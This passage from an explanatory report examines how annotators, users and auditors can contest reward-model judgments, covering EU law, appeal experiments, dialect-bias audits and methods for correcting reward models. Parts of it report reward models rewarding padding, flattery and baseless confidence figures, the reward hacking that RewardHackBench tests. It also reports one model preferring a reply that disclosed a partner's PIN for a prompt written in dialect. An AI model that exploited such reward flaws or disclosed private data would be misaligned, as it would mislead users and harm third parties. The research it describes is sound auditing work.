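The unanswered requests matter most for contestability in this case. According to the complaints, four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none got an answer. Bot Mutiny also relays a claim by DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, that Outlier's records of keystrokes and mouse movements could be turned into a video of a whole work session. If so, Scale AI would hold detailed evidence of whether a suspended annotator had worked carefully, but the annotator would not. Stewart's legal cases suggest that such evidence may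 help a challenger more than a good explanation would.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers online work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) mentions it as a source of guidance on algorithmic management in data work.

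The directive requires platforms to tell workers which main parameters their automated decision systems use and how important each one is. This is close to a decomposed explanation, but it explains decisions about the worker rather than a reward. Workers also have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person to discuss it with. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for any such decision, or for refusing to pay for work, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

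A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a written reply with adequate reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The former Outlier worker in the US waited three months and regained access through a personal contact.

Workers generally can't enforce these rights against a private company until their country has transposed the directive into national law, so an annotator in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait. The directive also doesn't require the reviewer to have expertise in the subject of the disputed work, so someone without that expertise could decide the business expert's appeal, even if the platform answers on time, in writing and with reasons.

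### A worker's rating and a reward model's judgment

Suppose a pharmacist working as an annotator prefers the answer with the safer dose, but the client's reward model scores the other answer higher. The vendor counts this as an error, and enough such errors lead to a suspension. The pharmacist can complain that the suspension was unfair and that the reward model scores a dangerous answer higher, but winning one complaint may not resolve the other. The vendor could restore the account while the client continues to train on the bad judgment, or the client could fix the model without anyone telling the vendor that the pharmacist was right.

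An annotator who contests both a penalty and the reward model's judgment can deserve to win only one of the challenges. If the guidelines were ambiguous and the annotator read them reasonably, the vendor should restore the annotator's rating even if the designers turn out to prefer the model's choice. If an annotator clicked through tasks without reading and happened to pick the better answer, a suspension may be fair even though the reward model is wrong.

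The two complaints usually concern different companies, too. Respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey worked for 28 vendors, and one, GlobalLogic, employed some of its workers through at least seven subcontractors. A vendor may be as unable to explain a client's reward model as the Houston school district was to explain SAS's secret formula. The directive would entitle the pharmacist to an explanation of the suspension, including the part the reward scores played in it. If the model's score had replaced the pharmacist's label with no effect on pay or access to work, the directive would not entitle the pharmacist to an explanation of that score.

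Good records would help with both complaints. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team seems to spend a quarter of its day answering complaints about quality errors. The client wants proof that its AI tool introduced the errors, so the writers search each document's version history for their source. A labelling platform could make this much easier by saving the two responses, the version of the guidelines in force, the annotator's choice and reason, and the reward model's component scores. The developer might also use the choice and reason as training data. Annotators should enter both before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could tailor their labels to match.

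## What can end users and auditors challenge?

An annotator can contest a reward model's judgment of two specific responses, but a chatbot user who gets a bad answer usually has only that answer to point to, because the reward model scored other responses during training.

If a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe together when they aren't, a pharmacist can confirm that the answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that any reward score was wrong. The reward model may have overrated confident answers. It may also have scored every medical answer correctly, while the chatbot learned the error from text it was trained on before reward training began. To test whether a particular score mattered, the developer would have to retrain the chatbot without it and compare the results. Because training uses a huge number of scores, the effect of removing one would probably be too small to distinguish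 from ordinary variation between training runs.

A user has more to contest if the chatbot generates several candidate answers and uses a reward model to pick one. The user could ask for the rejected candidates and their component scores, which chatbots generally don't show, and might find that the chatbot had discarded an answer with a correct warning in favor of a smoother one.

### When a score decides something about a person

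The same LLM judge and rubric that score a chatbot's essays in training could also mark a student's exam. The student would then have a specific essay and mark to challenge, and could be harmed if the mark were wrong. The mark may depend heavily on which judge the school chose, since some of the LLM judges that Sunkavalli tested were far harsher than others. Social media users can be in a similar position when a model scores their post as abusive and the platform removes it or suspends their account.

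Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. It must then normally offer safeguards, including at least the right "to obtain human intervention" (quoted in Huang and Grote), to give a point of view and to contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what evidence should lead to a reversal. It also probably doesn't help a student whose teacher considers the AI's mark before deciding the grade, because that decision isn't solely automated.

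The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. The CJEU's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

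The court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate. By that standard, telling a student that a grade is the average of five component scores would explain little. It would be more useful to tell the student that the essay lost marks for structure, and how much higher the structure score had to be for a better grade.

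The ruling also limits the kind of secrecy that the Houston teachers faced. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and may decide that the person should see only part of it. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

These GDPR rights could change because the European Commission has proposed amending the regulation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that the proposal was still in the legislative process and that disagreement had delayed a vote.

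### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also apply when a human makes the final decision. It lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

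The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 gives no right to a review. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

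It is also unclear how useful Article 86 is in December 2026. On paper, it has applied since 2 August. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but its new timetable does not list Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a school could argue that its grading system doesn't count as high-risk yet.

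Another provision could limit the right for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before the new date, the Act will apply to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private college that buys a grading system now and keeps its design unchanged might therefore never have to explain a mark under Article 86.

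The Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on complaints. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must normally explain why and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to a certified independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies.

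Judging from their wording, none of these laws seems to cover a reward score given in training. Article 22 and Article 86 apply only to decisions that significantly affect a particular person, and the Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply only to restrictions on a user's content or account. A training score ranks responses to a prompt, and any effect it has reaches everyone who later uses the chatbot. Even if the prompt came from a user's own conversation, the score would decide nothing about that user. Whether these laws apply depends on how an organisation uses a model, so the answer would be different if an employer used the same reward model to rank cover letters. Annotators have separate rights under the Platform Work Directive when such scores affect their accounts.

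### What happened when Reddit users appealed

A right to appeal doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the appeal carefully. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to help Reddit's volunteer moderators, who can ban members from their communities, cope with large numbers of appeals against those bans. The experiment didn't involve reward models, but any open appeal process would face the same problem of volume.

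A banned Reddit user can appeal by replying to the ban message, sometimes with a single sentence. Moderators then look through the user's past posts, ask questions and sometimes face insults. AppealMod shifts some of this work to the user. A bot replies to the appeal with a link to a form, which asks the user to describe what they did, what they would do differently and which rule led to the ban. The form also shows five comments and asks which the community should allow. Moderators see the appeal only after the user completes the form, and they still make the decision.

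Atreja and colleagues ran a four-month trial in 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with over 29 million members. They took 880 users who had appealed and randomly assigned each one to the usual process or to AppealMod.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
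| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read and granted almost as many. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to complete the form, so people with weak cases dropped out more often. Users who finished the form took a median of just under five minutes.

The results look less good for users. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw, instead of 60%. But only 24% of all the users assigned to AppealMod got an answer, compared with 60% under the usual process. Most users who gave up weren't abusive. Software classified 57 of the 442 initial appeals as toxic, and about two thirds of the remaining 385 users also abandoned the process. Nobody reviewed the abandoned appeals, so some of the bans may have been mistakes. Atreja and colleagues note that people whose first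 language isn't English may have found the form harder.

The experiment was also too small to show that AppealMod had no effect on successful appeals. The success rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, which was not statistically significant. A standard 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5, so the data don't rule out that AppealMod halved the success rate.

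Reddit moderators reviewing ban appeals sometimes discovered that they had missed a joke or some context, but they were also more likely to forgive users who apologised and showed that they understood the rules. A successful appeal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ban was wrong. Someone contesting an exam mark or a reward judgment needs a correction, so whether they are sorry is irrelevant. The appeal form could ask which component score was wrong and which passage proves it.

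People would also need to notice the reasons they were given. In a pilot of AppealMod, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned. Atreja and colleagues then added a question that made users copy the reason from the ban message.

### Challenging the rules collectively

Many complaints about chatbots are about a policy, such as when to refuse a request or how to discuss politics. A survey can show that many people disagree with a policy, which a single user's complaint cannot. In 2025 OpenAI compared the public's preferences with the behaviour its Model Spec prescribes.

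For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored existing rubric items and wrote their own. OpenAI also had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

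People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles such as fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

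OpenAI adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred some and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. Its internal reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about what the public wants but had no authority over the result. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

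The 80% figure may also overstate how closely the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves room for interpretation and that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences. The model may therefore have filled gaps in the document with preferences like the public's.

More importantly for contesting reward models, the exercise tested the written policy, not the scores used in training. A reward model could depart from the Model Spec on exactly the subjects where the public agrees with the Spec. Having the reward model score the same four responses would be an easy way to check. OpenAI released its dataset, so outsiders can run this check on open reward models, but only OpenAI can run it on its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

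OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the whole sample. This makes sense for choosing a default, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only a small group.

### Patterns that no single user can see

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge text less accurately in African American Language, also called African American English, than in what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response. They then translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with software that applied grammar and spelling rules checked by speakers of the dialect. A reward model that ignores dialect should pick the same response in both versions.

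All 17 reward models picked the better response less often in African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

A user could never detect a drop like this, because reward models also make many mistakes in standard English, and one bad verdict is almost no evidence that dialect mattered. An auditor can count the verdicts that change when only the dialect changes. Suppose 150 of the 1,843 verdicts go from right to wrong and 76 go from wrong to right, a net loss of 74, or 4%. If dialect made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a million audits. With 50 prompts, the same rates would produce about four changes for the worse and two for the better, which could easily be chance.

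Individual examples can lead people to suspect the wrong model of bias. In one of Mire and colleagues' examples, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a response that gave the PIN as 1234. That model's accuracy fell by only 1 point overall, which was not significant, so the example is a good reason to correct that judgment but a poor basis for ranking the models by bias.

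The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is more mixed. All 17 models gave lower scores to the machine-translated texts in African American Language. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The machine translations may have sounded unnatural, which could have lowered their scores. The human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike the material that reward models normally score.

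All 17 models also preferred replies in White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot as less desirable when it used African American Language, partly because they trusted it less. An auditor can measure the models' preference, but people from the community should have a say in whether to change it.

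### Averages can hide a bias too

A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a less consistent pattern. It tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both dialects, each with the same correct answer. Eight gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the direction depended on the task. On average, the scores favoured standard English by 0.43 points for algorithm problems and 0.04 for maths, and favoured the African American version by 0.08 for logic and 0.14 for planning. The four differences average only about 0.06 in favour of standard English, so an auditor who reported one overall figure would miss most of the pattern.

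The score gaps Yang found are harder to interpret than the drop in accuracy Mire and colleagues found. Yang compared scores for two differently worded prompts, and reward scores aren't comparable across prompts. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

Yang also scored single words and word fragments. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard English. An auditor who relied on a list of rewarded words would conclude that the models favour the dialect, even though they do not consistently score whole dialect texts higher.

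A decomposed reward model could make these audits more informative, although neither study tested one. Rewriting a correct answer in another dialect shouldn't change its accuracy. If ProbeRM's accuracy score fell, the auditor would have evidence of an error by the developer's own criteria. If only the clarity score fell, the developer might reply that some readers would find the answer harder to follow, and the dispute would then be about which readers' judgment should count. The auditor would still have to allow for the spillover between ProbeRM's components.

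### What access an auditor needs

The kind of access an auditor has determines which complaints the audit can support.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answers | Whether some groups get worse answers | Whether the reward model is responsible |
| Reward scores for responses the auditor submits | Whether changing the dialect or length changes the winner | Which quality the model marked down |
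| Component scores and the aggregation rule | Which component changed and how much it counted | What inside the model produced the change |
| The reward model's weights and internal activity | Which parts of the network affect the score | Whether annotators' labels taught it the bias |
| Preference data and annotators' instructions | Whether the labels favour one group or leave another out | How much each label influenced the model |

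The limits of the first row matter most for commercial chatbots. Yang found differences between the dialects at every stage examined, from how models split text into tokens to their final answers, so an auditor who finds that a closed chatbot gives worse answers in one dialect can't assume the reward model is the cause. Yang notes that commercial developers' training may widen or narrow the differences, and that outsiders can't check.

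An auditor could repeat Mire and colleagues' main test using only reward scores, but would need more than the scores to explain the result. Mire and colleagues suggest that African American Language may be underrepresented in the data used to train reward models, and they could support this only because some preference datasets are public.

### What reward-lens adds

If a developer releases a reward model's weights, an auditor can also look inside it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents an open-source toolkit for doing so. It makes use of the fact that an ordinary reward model's last step is a weighted sum. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and the score is

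score = w · h + b,

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Each layer of the network adds something to h, so the score splits exactly into a contribution from each part of each layer. In a network with 32 layers of two parts each, that gives 64 contributions, plus a starting value and the constant.

These contributions add up perfectly, but they don't show what the score depends on. Reward-lens can test that by replacing one part's activity with its activity on the other response, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring how far the score moves. For a pair of responses about helpfulness, the largest contribution in Skywork, a widely used open reward model, was 5.60 points and came from the last layer. Replacing that part's activity had almost no effect on the score, while doing the same for a part of the first layer with an unremarkable contribution moved the score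 by 30.31 points.

Nadaf repeated the comparison on three pairs for each of two models. The correlation between the size of a part's contribution and its measured effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs per model are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an exact breakdown can point to the wrong part. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late layer, whereas all later layers build on the first.

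The toolkit can also look for directions in the network's activity that correspond to concepts, then push the activity along them and measure the change in score. In Skywork, pushing towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and pushing towards "hedging", which is close to its opposite, raised it by 0.71. At least one of these directions probably captures something besides the concept it is named for, so the confidence result may not mean that the model rewards overconfident answers. "Agreement" had the largest effect, at 1.00, yet Skywork gave flattering answers lower scores in the toolkit's two direct tests of flattery. An auditor could use these results to choose which responses to edit and rescore, but the results alone wouldn't prove a complaint.

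Looking inside the model is also slow. Replacing all 64 parts for one pair of responses takes about 30 minutes on a high-end GPU, so doing it for all 1,843 pairs from Mire and colleagues would take more than five weeks. It would make more sense to find a pattern using ordinary scores, then look inside the model for only a few typical cases.

Nadaf points out that no such tool can examine the private reward models that leading developers use. For high-risk systems, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, request documentation through the regulator that supervises AI products. That regulator can ask the provider or deployer for it. But documents alone would not let these authorities run a dialect audit. For Mire and colleagues' main test, a developer would have to score 7,372 responses (two for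 each of the 1,843 prompts, in each of the two dialects), though it would not have to reveal its weights or training data.

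## How would a successful challenge change the reward model?

If an annotator's appeal or a dialect audit proves that a reward model got something wrong, the developer could correct a single score, change a criterion or its weight, retrain the model on new examples, or edit the model's parameters directly. A narrow correction can leave the same mistake in thousands of other judgments, but a broad one can change judgments that were right. No developer appears to have published a correction prompted by an outsider's appeal, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the corrections.

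### Correcting one score

In the narrowest correction, a reviewer overwrites one component score and the aggregation rule recalculates the reward. Concept bottleneck models are designed to allow this kind of correction. In simulations, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced a model's predicted concepts with the true ones, and the model's final decisions became more accurate with each group of concepts corrected. If the reward is a weighted sum and readability has a weight of 0.3, raising the readability score from 2 to 4 adds 0.6 to the reward. Laguna and colleagues calculated how far their model's reward would move if one concept took a fixed high or low value, but they used this only to choose which labels to collect and didn't have people correct any scores.

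A correction like this could make answer A win in the earlier five-component example, but it would not change the reward model, which could repeat the mistake on the next answer. The correction might also fix only part of the judgment. Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts include both correctness and truthfulness, and their model treats errors in the two as independent. If the model wrongly marks down a true statement on both, someone who gets the correctness score raised still has to contest the truthfulness score.

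*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a design that passes a correction on to related concepts. On bird photographs, this predicted concepts more accurately than a rival design. A similar method might help with ProbeRM, where one fault can lower all five scores. But it would also pass on mistaken corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that a model that gains more from correct changes to its concepts also loses more from incorrect ones.

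Accurate corrections can also make correct answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened the concepts that each image's labels listed as present. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this fixed 41% of the model's errors but made 2.7% of its correct answers wrong. On bird photographs, it fixed 61% of the errors but made 9.9% of the correct answers wrong. Because most of the answers were correct to begin with, the corrections fixed the answers for about 14% of all the bird photographs and made nearly 8% wrong.

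Correcting one of a reward model's scores can make the overall reward wrong if the error was cancelling out another. Suppose ProbeRM scores an answer 1 point too low for compliance and 1 point too high for accuracy, so the average is right. The person whose answer it is has an incentive to contest the compliance score but not the accuracy score. If the challenge succeeds, the answer's reward will be 0.2 points too high.

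### Reusing a correction

A correction is more useful if the developer can apply it again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory that stores each human correction to a model's concepts, together with the model's internal representation of that case. For each new case, the system finds the stored mistake with the most similar representation. If the two are close enough, it applies the stored correction. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged. The researchers set the cut-off as loosely as they could without letting reused corrections lower overall accuracy.

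In one test, researchers stored corrections for a set of bird photographs, then blurred the photographs, changed their colours or added noise. For altered photographs that were matched to a stored correction, the model's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Accuracy over the whole altered set rose only from 64.8% to 69.1%, which implies that about 5% of the photographs were matched. Retraining the model on the data behind the corrections raised overall accuracy further, to 74.7%.

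This was a favourable test, because the similar cases were altered copies of the originals and the corrections came from the dataset's own labels. Similarity would be harder to judge in a reward model. Two answers about the French Revolution could have almost the same internal representation even though only one gives the right date for the storming of the Bastille. Copying a corrected accuracy score from one to the other would create a new error. Reusing a correction seems safer when the model repeats the same misreading, such as marking answers down for breaking a word limit that the prompts never set.

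A cautious developer could use the memory only to select cases for a reviewer. Steinmann and colleagues tested how well the memory detects a model's mistakes on bird photographs, after training the model on images with misleading coloured patches. On a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100, the memory scored 85.1 and the model's own confidence scored 77.4.

A developer can also look up each correction stored in the memory and delete it if it turns out to be wrong, including any that someone submitted in bad faith. Removing one correction from a retrained model is much harder.

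### Changing a weight or a criterion

If a challenger shows that the reward model has the wrong priorities, the developer has to change the aggregation rule, and that change affects every judgment that uses the rule. This is easy in ProbeRM, where the developer would replace five equal weights with five others. In ArmoRM and Laguna and colleagues' model, a neural network computes the weights for each prompt, so the developer would have to retrain that network or override it for certain kinds of prompt.

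A developer that has kept past component scores can find out which results a new rule would reverse before adopting it. Suppose it raises accuracy's weight in ProbeRM from 20% to 40% and gives the other four components 15% each. Take any pair in which the losing answer led on accuracy by a points and the winning answer led on the other four components by a combined S points. The winner won because S was greater than a. Under the new weights it loses if

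0.40 × a > 0.15 × S,

which means that S is less than about 2.67 × a. So an answer that lost despite a 1-point lead on accuracy would now win, unless its rival led by more than 2.67 points on everything else. The developer could list all such pairs and have people read a sample from each kind of prompt, since the new weights may suit some kinds better than others.

Changing a criterion usually takes more work. A developer that uses an LLM judge can edit the rubric, but if a language model writes a new rubric for every prompt, each edit fixes the rubric for only one prompt. To fix the rest, the developer has to change the instructions for writing rubrics. In ProbeRM, the criteria guided the two teacher models, so the developer would have to get new scores from the teachers and then refit the affected probe.

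Refitting the clarity probe would not change ProbeRM's other four scores, because each probe has its own weights and the model underneath is frozen. That limits the side effects, but any influence that unclear writing has on the accuracy score would remain. The probes also rely on much the same parts of the frozen model. When Wang and colleagues, who developed ProbeRM, compared how much each probe drew on different layers, the largest gap they mention between one probe and the average of the others was 3.88 percentage points.

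### Retraining on corrected examples

Some faults, such as a learned preference for padding, don't appear in any formula. To fix one, a developer has to retrain the model. A single corrected pair would barely change the model, so the developer has to turn the complaint into many examples.

He and colleagues tried this with RewardExplainer. They examined 50 pairs of responses that one reward model had scored and identified six habits that it seemed to reward regardless of quality, including padding, polished wording and repeating back the user's details. They then took pairs that people had already judged and had GPT-4o add one of the habits to the worse response in each pair, leaving the better one unchanged. They discarded rewrites that made the worse response as good as the better one. Training on the remaining pairs teaches a reward model to prefer the better response even when the worse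 one is more polished.

To find out how much the targeting mattered, they also trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows the results on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

| Reward model | Before | With ordinary extra data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
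| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data worked best for all three models, but ordinary data achieved 60–70% of that improvement. A developer who retrains after a complaint and sees a better score therefore can't assume the specific fault is fixed, and would need to test for it separately.

The targeted training also lowered some scores. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, RM-Mistral fell from 63.5 to 62.2 and Skywork from 70.7 to 70.3. Skywork's score for resisting flattery fell from 79.5 to 77.1, though training on ordinary data lowered it even more. A successful complaint about padding could thus make the model slightly worse for people concerned about flattery.

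Another risk is training the reward model to penalize something that is often good. One of the six habits is adding precise statements of uncertainty to seem credible. In an example from He and colleagues, the question is about an AI model whose expected accuracy is around 70%, give or take 2 points. The rewritten answer adds a confidence level of 80–90% that has no basis in the question, and a reward model should not reward that. But "68–72%" would be a better answer than "around 70%", and a reward model trained against such ranges might score it lower.

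### Learning from written reasons

A corrected label records only which response should have won. People who appeal usually explain why, and an LLM judge can learn from that explanation too. If developers reward a judge only for picking the right response, they also reinforce any flawed reasons behind its choice. Wang and colleagues found such reasons behind many correct choices in their study of human critiques.

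Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 pairs of responses, only 12,000 of which came with a critique written by a person. A language model turned the human critiques into lists of key points. A helper model learned from these lists to write similar ones for other pairs, and to check whether a judge's critique covered each point, left it out or got it wrong. If a critique covers m points, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

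2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, leaves out one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If it had left out both, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a false reason lowers the score more than a missing one. During training, a judge earned a bonus based on this score if it chose the right response and nothing if it chose the wrong one, however good its critique was.

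Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of two judges averaged 69.2 with this method and 65.9 when it learned from the labels alone. The larger judge averaged 70.3 with the method and 67.4 with labels alone. Unreliable critiques accompanied 17.1% of the larger judge's correct choices, compared with 25.8% when the researchers removed the bonus. Li and colleagues also found that a few thousand human critiques already helped. This is encouraging because a developer is unlikely to receive tens of thousands of well-argued appeals.

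However, the human critiques in this experiment came from ordinary annotation. Appeals would be a skewed sample, because people rarely appeal when they win. A judge trained only on successful appeals would get many examples of low clarity scores that were wrong and none that were right, so it might start giving high clarity scores to everything. Mixing appeals with ordinary labelled pairs should reduce this bias. Challengers should also be able to check the key points that a language model extracts from their critique, since the model could miss their main argument.

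### Editing the model's weights

A developer can also change a reward model without any retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only w, the list of learned weights in the model's last step. For each of several named attributes, such as length, confidence and flattery, they find a direction C in the model's representations that tends to go with that attribute. They then remove some of the part of w that points in that direction:

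new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C,

where λ controls how much they remove.

For example, suppose w is (3, 4) and C is (1, 0). A response with the representation (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. With λ at 1, the new weights are (0, 4) and the score is 4. With λ at 0.5, the weights are (1.5, 4) and the score is 7.

Longer answers are often more thorough, so the first number probably measures some thoroughness as well as length, and the edit would reduce the credit for both. To limit this side effect, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on a validation set by more than a fixed amount.

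BiasReducer then selects edits for each new dataset, without using data on which responses people preferred. It favours attributes that strongly affect the reward scores there and edits that change those scores a lot. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The 18-point gain came on pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences, but it only raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

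The most useful edits differed across datasets and reward models. When the researchers took the single edit that had worked best on their original data and applied it everywhere, the gains were 6.6, 10.1 and only 1.0 points. So if a challenger proves that a reward model overrates long answers to coding questions, the developer should first test an edit for length on coding questions, and shouldn't assume medical answers need it too.

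Editing works even on reward models that have no named components. But a challenger couldn't tell from thousands of changed weights whether the developer had fixed the fault. It would be more informative to let the challenger resubmit the disputed responses, along with some new ones that have the same problem.

### Deciding whether a pattern justifies a change

Before making any of these wider corrections, a developer has to decide whether the complaint describes a real pattern. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose an algorithm for making such decisions. It applies to models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease. The model's owner sets aside cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. The algorithm then handles each challenge in four steps:

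1. The challenger names a group of cases that they think the model gets wrong.
2. The system calculates the model's average error on that group and multiplies it by the group's share of all the cases.
3. It adds a little random noise to the result and compares its size with a threshold, which also contains some noise.
4. If the result passes, the system adds its estimate of the average error to every prediction in the group. Otherwise, it rejects the challenge.

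Suppose a group makes up 5% of cases. The outcome happens in 57% of them, but the model's average prediction is 45%, which is 0.12 too low. Multiplying the group's share by this error gives 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006. Ignoring the noise, this exceeds a threshold of 0.005, so the system raises every prediction in the group by 0.12. The model's average squared error falls by 0.05 × 0.12², or 0.00072.

A group that makes up 1% of cases and has the same average error would get 0.0012, and the system would reject its challenge. The group would need an average error above 0.5 to pass. Small groups need a larger error because their averages are harder to measure, but this means a small minority could suffer a large error and have no remedy.

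The noise makes it safe to reuse the same cases for many challenges, because the results then reveal very little about any single case. Without it, people could keep adjusting their group until they found one where the model looked wrong by chance.

Roth and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every accepted challenge reflects a real error in the wider population and makes the model more accurate. For every rejected challenge, the group's share times its average error is at most roughly the threshold. The guarantee requires that the cases be a fresh random sample from that population and that the owner fix in advance how many challenges to plan for and how many the system can accept.

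The number of cases also limits how low the threshold can be. The minimum threshold shrinks with the cube root of that number, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, a threshold of 0.005 would need about 8 million cases (1/0.005³). A one-off test of a group chosen in advance would need far fewer. In the example above, 12,500 cases would give a standard error of about 0.001.

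An accepted challenge corrects only the group's average. Some predictions in the group may already have been right, and adding 0.12 makes those worse. Roth and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a hypothetical person, Kasey, about whom two good models still disagree after a process that makes them agree on almost everyone else. They suggest giving the few people in this position either more attention, for example from a panel of experts, or the benefit of the doubt.

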